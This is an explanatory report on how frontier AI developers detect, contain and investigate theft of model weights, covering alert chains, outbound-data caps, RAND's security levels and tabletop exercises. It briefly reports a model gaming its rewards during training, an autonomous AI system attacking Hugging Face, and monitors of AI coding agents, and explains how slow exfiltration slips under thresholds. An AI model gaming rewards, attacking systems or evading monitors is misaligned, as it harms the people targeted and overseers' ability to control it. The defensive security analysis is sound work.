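# Incident response readiness of frontier AI developers and how to assess it

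## What is incident response readiness, and what would show that a developer has it?

Incident response is the work of detecting, investigating, containing and recovering from a security breach. Readiness is how well an organisation could do that work if a breach began today. Frontier AI developers are companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, that train models at or near the most capable level. For them, one of the most serious breaches would be the theft of a model. A developer that is ready would notice the theft while it is under way and stop it before the thief has a complete copy. If it couldn't stop the theft in time, it could at least find out afterwards what was taken and who took it.

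People who work on AI security evidently think that much of the shared playbook for incident response remains to be written. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society, who ranked developing incident response frameworks and playbooks third among the field's most cost-effective options, though not among its ten most important. The ranking reflects opinions, and some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers.

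### Weights, checkpoints and who holds them

A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the protections that the developer builds around its own service, as Anthropic noted in May 2025 when it activated a stricter tier of safeguards called ASL-3. Training also produces checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during or after training, and engineers use them routinely. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview, which had begun to game its rewards, and resumed from an earlier checkpoint, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A developer therefore has to guard its checkpoints as well as the finished model, because a checkpoint from the last days of training is probably nearly as useful to a thief.

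Copies of a developer's model weights also sit on other companies' hardware. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists the company's main Claude models as available through its own services and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and a version for national security customers as available on Amazon's classified clouds. A model has to be in the memory of the machines that run it, which implies that there are copies on hardware Anthropic doesn't own. A developer that trains on a neocloud (a company such as CoreWeave or Nebius, whose main business is renting out AI chips and clusters) puts weights on that company's machines too. Contractors mostly use models through an interface that gives them no access to the weights, though a contractor who maintains the machines may have a way to reach them. This matters for incident response because the company that runs the hardware often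 keeps the logs and can shut the machines down.

A developer may not notice that its model weights have been stolen, because the thief takes a copy and the service keeps running. Ransomware victims, by contrast, soon learn of an attack because their systems stop working. The only traces of weight theft are in telemetry (the logs and signals that systems record), and even there the theft can look ordinary, since legitimate software reads the weights every time it loads the model onto a server.

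The loss is also permanent. A company can change a leaked password or cancel a stolen card, but it cannot recall a file from somebody else's disk or confirm that a thief who promises to delete the copy has done so. Interrupting the transfer at 60% is therefore much better than discovering it a day after it finished, when the thief has the model and responders can still close the route, warn others and prepare for misuse.

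### The response cycle, and how readiness differs from prevention

The usual reference for this work is SP 800-61, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For its third revision, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, arranged the subject under six functions:

- **Govern:** set the strategy, the policy and the lines of authority.
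- **Identify:** understand the organisation's assets and risks.
- **Protect:** put safeguards in place.
- **Detect:** find and analyse possible attacks.
- **Respond:** act on a detected incident.
- **Recover:** restore the affected systems.

NIST SP 800-61 Revision 3 treats Govern, Identify and Protect as preparation, and Detect, Respond and Recover as the incident response itself. Lessons from all six functions feed into a category called Improvement. The 2012 revision described a simple cycle, from preparation through detection and containment to a review at the end. That suited a period when incidents were rare and a team could usually finish responding within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so Revision 3 recommends that staff share lessons as they find them.

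During the incident response cycle, analysts review adverse events and declare an incident when the facts meet criteria the organisation set in advance. NIST's definition of an incident includes an occurrence that "imminently jeopardizes" the confidentiality of information, so a developer can declare one before an intruder has taken any model weights. Responders then judge how serious the incident is, contain it, remove the intruder's means of access and restore normal operation.

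When model weights are stolen, nearly all of the value of the incident response cycle lies in detection and the first steps of the response. Recovery usually means restoring clean backups, rebuilding machines and changing passwords, which keeps the intruder from coming back but does nothing about the stolen copy. Responders sometimes steer an intruder into a monitored sandbox to gather evidence, and Nelson and colleagues warn that the delay can be dangerous because the intruder may reach other systems. This tactic looks worse for weight theft, because an intruder who can still reach the weights may copy gigabytes every hour that responders spend watching.

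Readiness determines what happens once an intruder reaches the weights. It differs from prevention, which lowers the chance of that happening and belongs mostly under Protect. Anthropic similarly divides its security measures into preventive, detective and responsive controls, and its February 2026 list of ten notable measures is mostly preventive. Eight restrict what an attacker can do, for example by requiring a second employee to approve access to weights or by making privileged users log in again every hour. One is central monitoring, and one is a limit on outbound data, which both hinders and exposes theft. None describes who would respond or how quickly. The same document excludes state attackers with novel techniques, and insiders with persistent access to the systems that process weights, from the threats that the ASL-3 protections are meant to stop. Detection and response matter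 more against these attackers, who are also the most likely to evade them.

The absence of known thefts is weak evidence of readiness, because the developer may have faced no serious attempt, blocked several, or missed one. A written plan is slightly better evidence if it settles questions that would otherwise take hours to resolve. Nelson and colleagues advise that the policy state which roles can disconnect or shut down equipment, and that contracts with cloud providers specify who may act on the customer's behalf, including by switching off a service immediately. A developer provides stronger evidence if it can show when its staff noticed someone copying a large file out of a protected system, in a test or a real incident, and when they cut the connection.

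### Four steps from a log entry to a severed connection

Stopping a theft in progress takes four steps. The systems must log the activity, and monitoring software must turn the log entry into an alert. A person must then escalate the alert to someone with the authority to stop systems or declare an incident, and someone must act before the copy is complete. (NIST uses "elevation" for bringing in higher management and "escalation" for adding resources. Here, "escalation" covers the first and some of the second.)

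Suppose the odds of success at the four steps are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The numbers are invented. Each is conditional on the step before, so 0.7 is the chance of an alert given that the activity reached the logs. Conditional odds multiply:

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.189

The developer stops about 19% of thefts, although no single step looks hopeless. To stop 90%, it would need about 97% at every step.

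| Step | Odds now | Thefts stopped if this step gains 0.1 | Thefts stopped if this step never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems log the activity | 0.9 | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| Software raises an alert | 0.7 | 21.6% | 27.0% |
| A person escalates it | 0.6 | 22.1% | 31.5% |
| Someone acts in time | 0.5 | 22.7% | 37.8% |

Improving the weakest step raises the total most. Perfect logging would add two percentage points, while a team that always acted in time would double the total. The effort required can change which step is best to improve first. If a week's work would take logging to 1.0 and a year's work would take the last step to 0.6, improving logging gains more for the time spent.

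Improving one step can also make another worse. A developer could make its alerts more sensitive and raise the second figure from 0.7 to 0.9. If the extra false alarms wear down the analysts and the third figure drops from 0.6 to 0.45, the total falls to 18%, slightly worse than before. Nelson and colleagues assume that people cannot review every event and recommend software that filters events down to a manageable number, but the filter can also remove signs of a real incident.

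Anthropic has published figures for a similar system that looks for misbehaviour by its own AI coding agents rather than for theft. As of February 2026, an AI supervisor flagged on the order of 10,000 items a week. A second model discarded common false positives, a summarising tool condensed the rest, and a researcher read the summaries plus about 20 full transcripts. In a pilot test, the supervisor caught 91% of 187 synthetic attack scenarios. The company had not included the second model in that test, so the chance that a real attack would have reached the researcher could be much lower than 91%.

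Outsiders sometimes discover a theft and report it. NIST's guide recommends that organisations have a channel for such reports and take them seriously. A channel is easy to add, but a tip about stolen weights may well arrive after the transfer has finished.

### Detection time against transfer time

In the last step of the chain, the developer has to stop the theft of model weights before the transfer finishes. It has some control over how long the transfer takes, because weights are unusually large files (Anthropic refers to "multi-terabyte model weights") and the developer can limit the speed of outbound connections. Two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, take about 4.4 hours to transfer at 1 gigabit per second and about 3.7 days at 50 megabits per second.

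In a response that is respectable by ordinary standards, an alert might come an hour after the copying starts. An analyst opens it three hours later and needs another hour to reach someone with authority, who cuts the connection in 30 minutes. By then, 5.5 hours after the copying started, a thief on the faster link has had the whole file for an hour, while a thief on the slower link has about 124 gigabytes, some 6% of it. The same people did the same work in both cases, so only the cap on outbound traffic prevented the loss of the whole file. A developer can therefore use such a cap to raise the fourth figure in the chain without hiring anybody.

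Ryan Greenblatt set out an early version of the idea in February 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Exfiltration means moving data out of an organisation's systems without permission. He proposed limiting the total data leaving the servers that run a model, so that even an attacker who completely controlled them could not get the weights out over the network. He put the chance that this would work cheaply at about 25%, and said he was not a security expert. Guards and searches would still be needed to stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

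A cap on outbound data is hard to set tightly because the developer also has to send answers to customers. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg (2026) guessed that OpenAI sends out roughly a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is roughly a terabyte in size. A cap just large enough for the customers would then let a thief take the model in one day. Rinberg proposes compressing the answers before they are sent, so that the cap can be lower. On chatbot conversations, compression with a language model raised the minimum time for a theft to about five days, and adapting that model to the subject of the text raised it to about ten. Rinberg stresses that these are rough estimates, and one reader put both the daily traffic per data centre and the model size at anywhere from 1 to 10 terabytes. Another reader objected that a thief who used the whole link would cut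 off service to every customer, which someone would surely notice. That seems right. A thief who wants to avoid detection can use only the spare capacity, so the theft should take longer than the minimum.

Developers have begun to build such limits. In May 2025, Anthropic described its bandwidth controls as preliminary and expected the limits eventually to be low enough that a theft would be very difficult to finish before it was detected. By the end of August 2026, Anthropic had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and had expanded what it can observe on individual machines. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written for the top level of RAND's scale for protecting model weights, goes further and calls for caps enforced in hardware, which hold even if nobody detects the attempt. It adds the condition that the model must be much larger than the output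 that has to leave.

An outbound limit gives a developer more time, but this helps only if people are watching and able to act. That is presumably why *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) pairs such limits with an established response procedure and rapid revocation of access.

A thief can avoid setting off the alarm by taking the data slowly. Suppose the developer sets an alarm at 50 gigabytes of unexplained outbound data a day, and the thief takes 40. The alarm never sounds, and the thief has all two terabytes in 50 days. Forty gigabytes is 4% of the daily terabyte in Rinberg's estimate, so it could easily go unnoticed within the normal variation in customer traffic. Lowering the threshold brings back the false alarms. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) reports both problems in experiments on model outputs. Some slow leaks never triggered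 the monitor, while a simpler alarm, checked at every response, eventually fired on nearly all harmless traffic.

A slower theft gives the developer more chances to catch it. If a theft lasts 50 days and the developer has an independent 2% chance of noticing it each day, the developer will catch it about 64% of the time. Independence is doubtful, though, because a monitor that cannot detect the thief's method on the first day will probably not detect it on the fiftieth. A second kind of evidence helps more than extra days of the same monitoring. For example, an account reading a checkpoint it has no reason to open reveals the theft however little data is taken each day.

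### Working out afterwards what was taken

Some thefts will succeed or come close, and the developer will then have to find out what happened. This is the other half of readiness, and it depends on records that the developer must start keeping long before the breach. Investigators need to know which checkpoint the intruder opened, which account they used, how much data left, where it went and whether the copy was complete. The answers come from different logs, so a gap in any of them leaves a question unanswered. Storage logs show who read a file, network logs show how many bytes went where, and login records connect an account to a machine.

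The thief in the earlier example takes 40 gigabytes a day for 50 days, which adds up to the whole two-terabyte model. If the developer keeps its network logs for only 30 days and notices the theft on the last day, the surviving logs show 1.2 terabytes leaving. An investigator who trusts them could conclude in good faith that the thief got little more than half the model. For the same reason, a company's statement that it found no evidence of stolen weights means very little unless complete logs cover the whole period in question.

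Nelson and colleagues call the size of an incident one of the hardest things to determine. They warn that a superficial search for other compromised systems can let an intrusion continue unnoticed indefinitely. Several of their recommendations address this problem. They advise organisations to send logs constantly to a small number of central servers, which also makes it harder for an intruder on one machine to erase traces of the intrusion. They also recommend keeping an inventory of data that records each item's location and owner. An AI developer's inventory would have to include its checkpoints, because the developer can't tell whether a checkpoint was stolen if it didn't know the checkpoint existed. Finally, they recommend weighing the cost of keeping evidence against the chance of needing it in court.

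Wiping and rebuilding a compromised machine is the quickest way to be sure it is safe, but it may destroy evidence that investigators need. Disconnecting the machine from the network first stops the transfer and leaves its contents intact. A developer can practise this sequence before an incident.

The victim of an attack may lack the information needed to identify the attacker. In July 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face announced an attack by an autonomous AI system, and days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*).

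### Four clocks, and the trouble with averages

Four measures describe how fast all this goes. Usage varies between companies, so a figure means little unless it comes with its starting point.

- **Time to detect** runs from the start of the harmful activity, here the copying, to the first alert about it.
- **Time to escalate** runs from that alert until it reaches a person with the authority to act.
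- **Time to contain** runs from then until no more data can leave.
- **Dwell time** runs from the intruder's first access to the intruder's detection. It includes any period of quiet exploration before the copying starts.

The total of the first three must be shorter than the time it takes to transfer the weights. Dwell time instead measures how long the intruder had to look around, collect credentials and prepare. An intruder can spend two months inside a network and still trigger an alarm 20 minutes after accessing the weights.

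Companies often quote averages of these measures, which can be badly misleading. Suppose a team contains nine incidents in 20 minutes each and a tenth in 40 hours. The mean is 4.3 hours, which is far from any of the ten actual times and slightly less than the 4.4 hours needed to transfer two terabytes at a gigabit per second. If the tenth incident involved the weights, the attacker would have finished copying them long before the team contained it.

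Each average is also misleading in its own way. An average time to detect covers only detected incidents, so it excludes the thefts that nobody found, which are the worst ones. An average time to escalate excludes alerts that an analyst wrongly dismissed, and it combines alerts raised during working hours with those raised overnight on a public holiday. An average time to contain combines infected laptops with training clusters, which people hesitate to shut down because doing so may halt work worth millions.

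Time to contain can also be short even when the exposure was long. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a 2026 case in which a few contractors had unauthorised access to Anthropic's models, though not to the weights. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it, but it had been open for several weeks.

Average dwell time can also rise when a developer improves. If a new monitoring system uncovers an intruder who has been inside for a year, the average goes up, and a company that watched only that number would conclude that its security had got worse. Where old logs have expired, investigators cannot see the first access, so the dwell time they report is only a minimum. A list of individual incidents and tests, including the slowest, with all four times for each, is harder to summarize but is much better evidence.

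## What have RAND and later security standards found about detecting the theft of a model?

The scale of security levels for model weights comes from one report, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It divides attackers into five classes by capability and defines five levels, SL1 to SL5, by which class a developer can keep out. RAND is a nonprofit research organisation in the US, though one of the report's authors worked for Pattern Labs, the security assessor now called Irregular. The report analyses threats and sets out the measures that well-placed experts thought a developer should have in place, most of which are for prevention. It includes no audit of a named company, so it cannot show whether OpenAI or Anthropic, for example, would notice a theft.

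### How RAND built the scale

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* draws on published records and interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and the rest included government security officials, people from the security industry, independent AI experts and specialists in insider threats. The report lists 38 attack vectors, meaning ways to reach and copy the weights, in nine categories. They range from stolen passwords and unpatched software to bribery, compromised suppliers and military takeover. RAND found real attacks that had used most of these methods. It included a few others because most of the experts who commented thought them likely to emerge, or because several experts vouched for them without public evidence.

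The experts then helped to score each vector from 1 to 5 for how likely each class of attacker was to carry it out in a single operation. The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with only SL1 defences, so they do not apply to a developer with better ones. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and they agreed much more about the three weaker classes of attacker than about the two strongest.

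RAND placed each defence at the lowest level where a developer would need it. Only states can use eight of the 38 attack vectors, so the defences against those appear at SL4 or SL5. Each level has a goal, which is the class of attacker to stop, and a benchmark, which is a list of measures that the experts expected to achieve the goal. RAND stresses that the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

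The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL3 also has every measure from SL1 and SL2. RAND labelled each group of measures with a function from an earlier version of NIST's framework, such as Protect, Detect or Respond, so the reader can count the measures that concern detection and response.

| Level | Attackers the developer should stop | Measures added | Labelled Detect | Labelled Respond |
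|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | 40 | 4 | 2 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | 40 | 8 | 1 |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | 41 | 9 | 0 |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 17 | 1 | 0 |

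RAND labels 25 of the 164 measures (15%) Detect or Respond, and none Recover. The labels are only a rough guide. For example, RAND put the SL1 access log under Protect and the round-the-clock response team under Identify. Adding the log and every measure about the size and skill of the security team brings the total to 35, about a fifth. More than half of the Detect measures are tests and reviews, such as attempted break-ins, rather than monitoring.

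### The detection and response measures at each level

At SL1, a developer logs which account opened the weights and when. Its software reports suspicious logins, and its IT staff can quickly remove a compromised account or device. The security team, which may be one person, looks for flaws at least once a year. It can also handle a simple breach, including checking the logs afterwards and fixing the weakness that allowed it.

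SL2 includes most of what an ordinary company would recognise as incident response. The developer records every sensitive interaction, including any direct access to the weights, in a log that nobody can edit. It either prevents stray copies of the weights or regularly searches its network for them. It has written procedures for detecting threats, a funded response team and qualified people on call at all hours, who may work for an outside firm. It reports confirmed or suspected severe breaches to law enforcement. It also monitors its security settings, tracks every device on its network and runs software that combines detection and response. Before the developer treats the system as secure, an accredited outside organisation tries to break in. The security team also sends staff fake phishing messages, and a bounty programme rewards outsiders who report flaws.

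Continuous monitoring for theft starts at SL3. Software looks for unusual behaviour, such as a jump in data traffic, very long connections or large amounts of model output that no human could read, and staff check a sample of sensitive traffic by hand. The software also totals activity for each customer and across all customers, to detect attacks spread over many small sessions. The developer checks frequently for signs of an existing intrusion, compares its software with a trusted master copy and has the premises swept for intruders and hidden devices.

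SL3 also includes honeypots, decoys that raise an alarm when anyone touches them, such as a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has access to. A honeypot could expose even a slow theft, but RAND notes that many experts believe honeypots are ineffective. Another measure is a simple way for employees to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Department of Defense study of convicted employees who had taken data out. In almost 40% of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. The study covers only employees who were caught, so the figure for all insiders is probably lower.

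SL3 also has much stricter requirements for testing and staffing. An elite outside red team (testers authorised to attack the developer as a real adversary would) gets substantial funding, the system's design and code, and an employee's credentials, so it can test what an insider could do. The security team has at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's headcount, whichever is greater, and at least one member has hands-on experience with state-level hacking.

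At SL4, the developer has to assume that an intruder can tamper with software, so it protects the logs with hardware, such as one-way links that carry them to a separate network where the intruder cannot edit them. The monitoring software raises an alert about any activity outside a small, well-understood set. Changes to the code that controls access to the weights wait at least 24 hours, so that several people can see and block them. The developer continually checks every device with access for signs of compromise, and runs some monitoring systems that most employees cannot see. Staff know whom to tell about suspected illegitimate access, including the FBI if a senior company official is involved. The security team grows to about 100 people, at least ten of whom have experience with state-level attackers.

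SL4 is also the first level at which the developer directly tests whether weights can get out. Software inside the protected environment repeatedly tries to copy itself and to contact an address on the internet. A human team starts from the server that holds the weights and looks for creative ways to take data out. The outside red team must have a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services, and it tests the buildings as well as the network.

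SL5 adds frequent physical inspections of devices for signs of tampering and a team that hunts for undiscovered software flaws, but nothing under monitoring or incident response. Nearly everything else at this level concerns isolation, guards and suppliers. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5.

### No deadline for noticing a theft

These lists contain very little about how to respond after an alarm. Only three measures are labelled Respond, namely the response procedures, the reporting of breaches at SL2, and the honeypot, which is really a means of detection. From SL3 upwards, RAND adds people and monitoring but almost no new instructions for using them. One reason is that RAND left planning for the harm that follows a theft out of scope.

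The benchmarks set deadlines for installing critical software updates (two days on employees' devices at SL3) but not for detecting an intruder, escalating an alert or cutting a connection. They also set no minimum period for keeping logs. A developer could therefore have every SL3 measure in place and still take a week to notice a theft that took a few hours.

At the higher levels, RAND compensates by slowing the thief down. At SL4, hardware limits the data leaving the protected environment to a small share of the weights' size. At 5% a year, for example, a full copy would take 20 years. RAND warns that a compressed or partial copy may be nearly as useful, and suggests assuming that the useful part is at least ten times smaller than the file. That reduces the time to two years, which still gives a slow team enough time to respond. The experts disagreed heatedly about whether such limits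 work and whether a business could operate under them. A developer that decides against them needs to detect theft quickly, but the benchmarks set no target for detection speed.

RAND also gives reasons to doubt that a developer would detect the strongest attackers quickly. It says that most advanced persistent threats (long intrusions by capable groups, often states) last for years before anyone discovers them. It bases this on an earlier RAND study of undisclosed software flaws, but how long a flaw stays secret doesn't show how long an intruder stays hidden. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. This evidence is more direct, but outsiders cannot check it, and a victim may have detected an attack without disclosing it.

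### What later standards add

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* turns RAND's top level into engineering requirements. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from AI developers, limited the first draft, of March 2026, to things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The draft supplements NIST SP 800-53, a US catalogue of security controls. It covers ten of the catalogue's control families and leaves out those on audit logs, incident response and security assessment. The task force says developers will also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, which it plans to map in later versions, so the omission reflects the order of work and doesn't mean that it considers detection unimportant.

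The order is debatable, though, because the Task Force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, and hiring the 100 or so security staff that RAND expects by SL4 could easily take longer.

The draft requires organisations to test whether data can get out, but lets each one choose how often. It also calls for traffic analysis and a response capability, and refers to NIST's general controls for the details. Somebody must respond to a physical intrusion alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the facility stores sensitive material, but the draft sets no response time for an alarm about data leaving the network.

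Instead, the draft relies on its hardware cap on outbound data, though it does not yet specify how low the cap should be. Transfers too large for the cap must go on encrypted physical media, and stealing a drive would leave no trace in the network logs. The draft's main protection against an insider stealing a drive is to require two people for operations on the weights.

Ordinary monitoring may also not work in a data centre that trains frontier models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) surveys the most widely used security standards and examines where their assumptions fail in such a centre. Many are based on the assumption that the traffic worth inspecting passes between the centre and the outside world. During training, however, the chips exchange huge volumes of data with each other, over links with no point where security software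 could inspect it. The Foundation concludes that monitoring methods from ordinary corporate IT may be infeasible at this volume.

Being unable to inspect the links between chips is probably a limited problem for detecting theft. The thief has to get the copy out of the building, and a developer can still monitor outbound traffic, which is a small fraction of what moves inside. The bigger danger is losing an early warning. An intruder may first copy a checkpoint from protected storage to a less protected machine, and the transfer could go unnoticed among the internal traffic unless someone is watching the storage logs.

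The Foundation for American Innovation also points out that containment means losing computing time, which makes the decision harder. As an invented example, suppose an idle cluster costs $100,000 an hour, checking an alert takes three hours and a theft would cost the developer $1 billion. Stopping the cluster during the check would cost $300,000, which is worthwhile if the chance of a real theft is above 0.03%, so even quite weak evidence would justify it. But with eight such alerts a day, the cluster would never run. The person on call may also well hesitate to accept a certain cost now to avoid an unlikely loss. It helps to have a cheaper option ready, such as cutting only the outbound connections, which may leave a training run at a single site undisturbed.

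The Foundation found no common vocabulary for events such as weight theft, and recommends a set of definitions with a response playbook for each type of incident. Gekker and colleagues recommend much the same. They ranked playbooks third among priorities, based on interviews, a workshop with 14 participants and difficulty ratings from seven other experts. The ranking score combines importance, the effort required and how much others are already doing, so a high rank partly reflects how little work is already under way.

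In their discussion of playbooks, Gekker and colleagues describe current responses to AI incidents as "fragmented and sometimes improvised". They list model theft among the incidents that existing frameworks largely don't cover, with no clear way to detect the attack, identify the attacker or repair the damage. This is the expert judgement of that section's writers, not a result of the workshop or a measurement of any company.

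The judgement seems somewhat too strong for theft. Copying weights is a form of data theft, and the same authors accept that established practices cover data leaks. Existing playbooks are more likely to lack the parts specific to AI, such as which checkpoints exist and whom to warn if a dangerous model has been stolen. Of the actions the paper suggests for AI developers, isolating servers and revoking access could interrupt a theft, but returning to an earlier checkpoint helps only if someone has tampered with the model.

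A thief may not need the weights and could instead steal the techniques and design know-how that make models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied RAND's method to these insights. It identified 44 attack vectors, again in nine categories, and proposed five levels of protection. An insight can consist of a few lines of code, and a spy can pick it up from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. An alarm based on data volume would not detect this, and there is no long transfer to interrupt. The proposed protection relies mainly on compartmentalisation, which means limiting how many people and systems hold a complete insight.

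Responders who stop a thief after 6% of the weights have been copied may think they succeeded, but the thief may have read the training code in the first few minutes. That could be the more serious loss, so a developer investigating any intrusion should check what the thief read as well as how much data was taken.

### Estimates of where developers are today

The published estimates of developers' current security levels are opinions, mostly from people who work on the problem. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, gave the most detailed one in *Security*, a May 2025 conference talk (Thiergart, 2025). She estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, that a few advanced ones might have been starting on SL4, and that some were much lower. She called this her own estimate and said that nobody states the levels publicly. It is probably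 an informed guess, since her work brings her into contact with developers' security teams, but it is now a year and a half old.

Other assessments give similar levels. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts frontier AI companies at roughly SL3. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts most of them at SL2 or SL3 and suggests that SL5 could take five years of research and development. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argued that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier AI system and defend it against the top operations of the most capable states, though he did not assign levels to companies.

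The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because these people are not independent. Thiergart is an author of the SL5 Standard, and Nevo led the RAND report and is a senior author of *AI Security Priorities*. People who work together and talk to the same developers are likely to share impressions and errors.

People also use the levels to mean different things. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's levels for its recommendations, but according to a footnote quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company means RAND's goals and principles, not the concrete measures. Someone who puts a developer at SL3 may therefore mean that it has the measures on the list, or that it could stop a crime syndicate. In either case, an outsider can't tell from the level how good the developer's detection is, because a single figure averages over strengths and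 weaknesses. A developer could have strict limits on outbound data and a poor response team, or the reverse.

### Would a developer below SL4 miss a theft?

If these estimates are right, most developers are below SL4. They might still notice a theft, because a developer can miss SL4 for reasons unrelated to detection. Of the 41 measures RAND adds at SL4, 32 have neither a Detect nor a Respond label. These include vetting investors, removing cameras and speakers from machines, and using chips that keep the weights encrypted while the model runs. RAND also suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet the SL4 rules for storing weights. If so, a developer that uses one would be below SL4 however good its monitoring was.

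Much of the detection that RAND recommends also comes at lower security levels. A developer that has everything on the SL3 list keeps logs that nobody can edit, watches for unusual traffic and has qualified people on call at all hours. It should have a fair chance of noticing a disgruntled engineer or a criminal gang that copies the weights at full speed. At SL2, the developer has the logs and the people but does not yet search continuously for unusual activity around the weights, so the logs could record a theft without anyone reading them. The step from SL2 to SL3 therefore probably matters more for noticing an ordinary thief than the step from SL3 to SL4. The uncertainty in the estimates is important because most of them put developers somewhere around that first step.

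The inference is much stronger for a state-backed group. SL4 adds measures against intruders who can alter logs or make a theft look like normal traffic. Without those measures, a skilled and patient group could plausibly take the weights unnoticed, though it might still be detected if it made a mistake, touched a decoy or alarmed an employee.

A developer at SL4 might still lose its weights because it responds too slowly. The benchmarks describe which security measures a developer has, not how well they work. Of the four steps from a log entry to a severed connection, they cover logging and alerts in some detail, but barely address whether an analyst will escalate the alert at 3 a.m. or whether anyone will be willing to stop a training run.

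The exfiltration tests at SL4 come closest to answering that question, and a developer can run them without implementing the rest of the level. As RAND describes them, they show whether data can get out. They also show how long staff take to respond if the developer runs them without warning the people on call and records when the alert appeared, who picked it up and when the connection was cut.

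## What do tabletop exercises test, and what do they leave untested?

In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through how they would respond to an invented incident. It is cheap because it requires no real attack and no pause in training. It also addresses the two steps that RAND's benchmarks barely cover: escalating an alert and acting on it in time.

### How an exercise works

The planners start with a question, such as whether night staff could stop a suspected theft without waiting for the chief executive. They write a scenario that makes participants answer it and divide the scenario into injects, which are new facts that a facilitator hands out at set times. The participants play their own roles. For a theft of model weights, they should include an on-call analyst, an engineer who can disconnect servers, a lawyer, a press officer and an executive. Observers stay out of the discussion and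 write down who decided what, when and on whose authority.

After the exercise, the planners write an after-action report that lists what went wrong. Each problem should get a fix, a person responsible and a deadline, and someone has to check later that the fix happened. This last stage is easy to neglect. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) note in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, a study of the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, that health services keep identifying the same lessons from exercises and real emergencies, which suggests that they often don't act on them. A list of completed fixes is therefore better evidence of readiness than a statement that an exercise took place.

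Skryabina and colleagues distinguish discussion-based exercises from operation-based ones. In a discussion, people describe what they would do, under little pressure, and an afternoon can usually cover several days of events. In an operation-based exercise, they carry out the actions with their usual equipment, normally in real time. The simplest operation-based exercise is a drill on one task. A functional exercise tests coordination and command, and a full-scale exercise tests every major part of the plan. Earlier studies found that operation-based exercises exposed errors that discussions had missed, though they take much more time and money. The usual advice is to hold a discussion first.

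In a tabletop discussion at an AI developer, an engineer might say she would revoke a contractor's account, and the facilitator would move on. In a functional exercise, she would have to revoke a test account with the live tool, and might discover that her permission had expired or that open sessions keep running for another hour. A discussion also can't measure time to contain, because an engineer's statement that she would cut the connection in ten minutes is only an estimate.

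### The AI exercises on public record

In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts took part in the four-hour exercise at a Microsoft building in Virginia. Participants included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Scale AI, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Departments of Defense and Justice. Neither Anthropic nor Google is on the published list, though it ends with "other leading technology firms".

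In the first exercise, participants faced an attack on a system that uses AI and worked through how their organisations would share information and cooperate. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, a second exercise tested a draft playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. The playbook followed in 2025. It is meant to coordinate the response between companies and governments, so it matters most once a company knows it has a problem and has decided to tell someone.

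CISA's announcement and its page on the series don't describe any decisions that went wrong or give response times, and the companies' published statements mostly praise the event. Individuals have given more specific lessons. Clayton Romans, a CISA official, told CyberScoop that part of the work was agreeing on a vocabulary with companies that were new to the field. In a personal note in *Thoughts*, josephtlucas called the exercise valuable but objected that "information sharing" is too broad a problem to solve as a whole. A group like this can include a company's customers, competitors and suppliers, and he suspected that channels may already exist and that companies stay silent because the risks of sharing seem to outweigh the benefits. A developer that suspects its weights have been stolen may likewise not want its rivals to be among the first to know.

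Other exercises have moved further from the work of a security team. *AI & Cyber* (2025) describes a scenario, written for the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, in which an intruder poisons an AI supplier's training data to attack a fictional airport. For *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) simulated an AI crisis four times with people playing the US president's senior security advisers. The exercise in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* probably comes closest to a theft. Its players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI developer, followed by signs of foreign interference.

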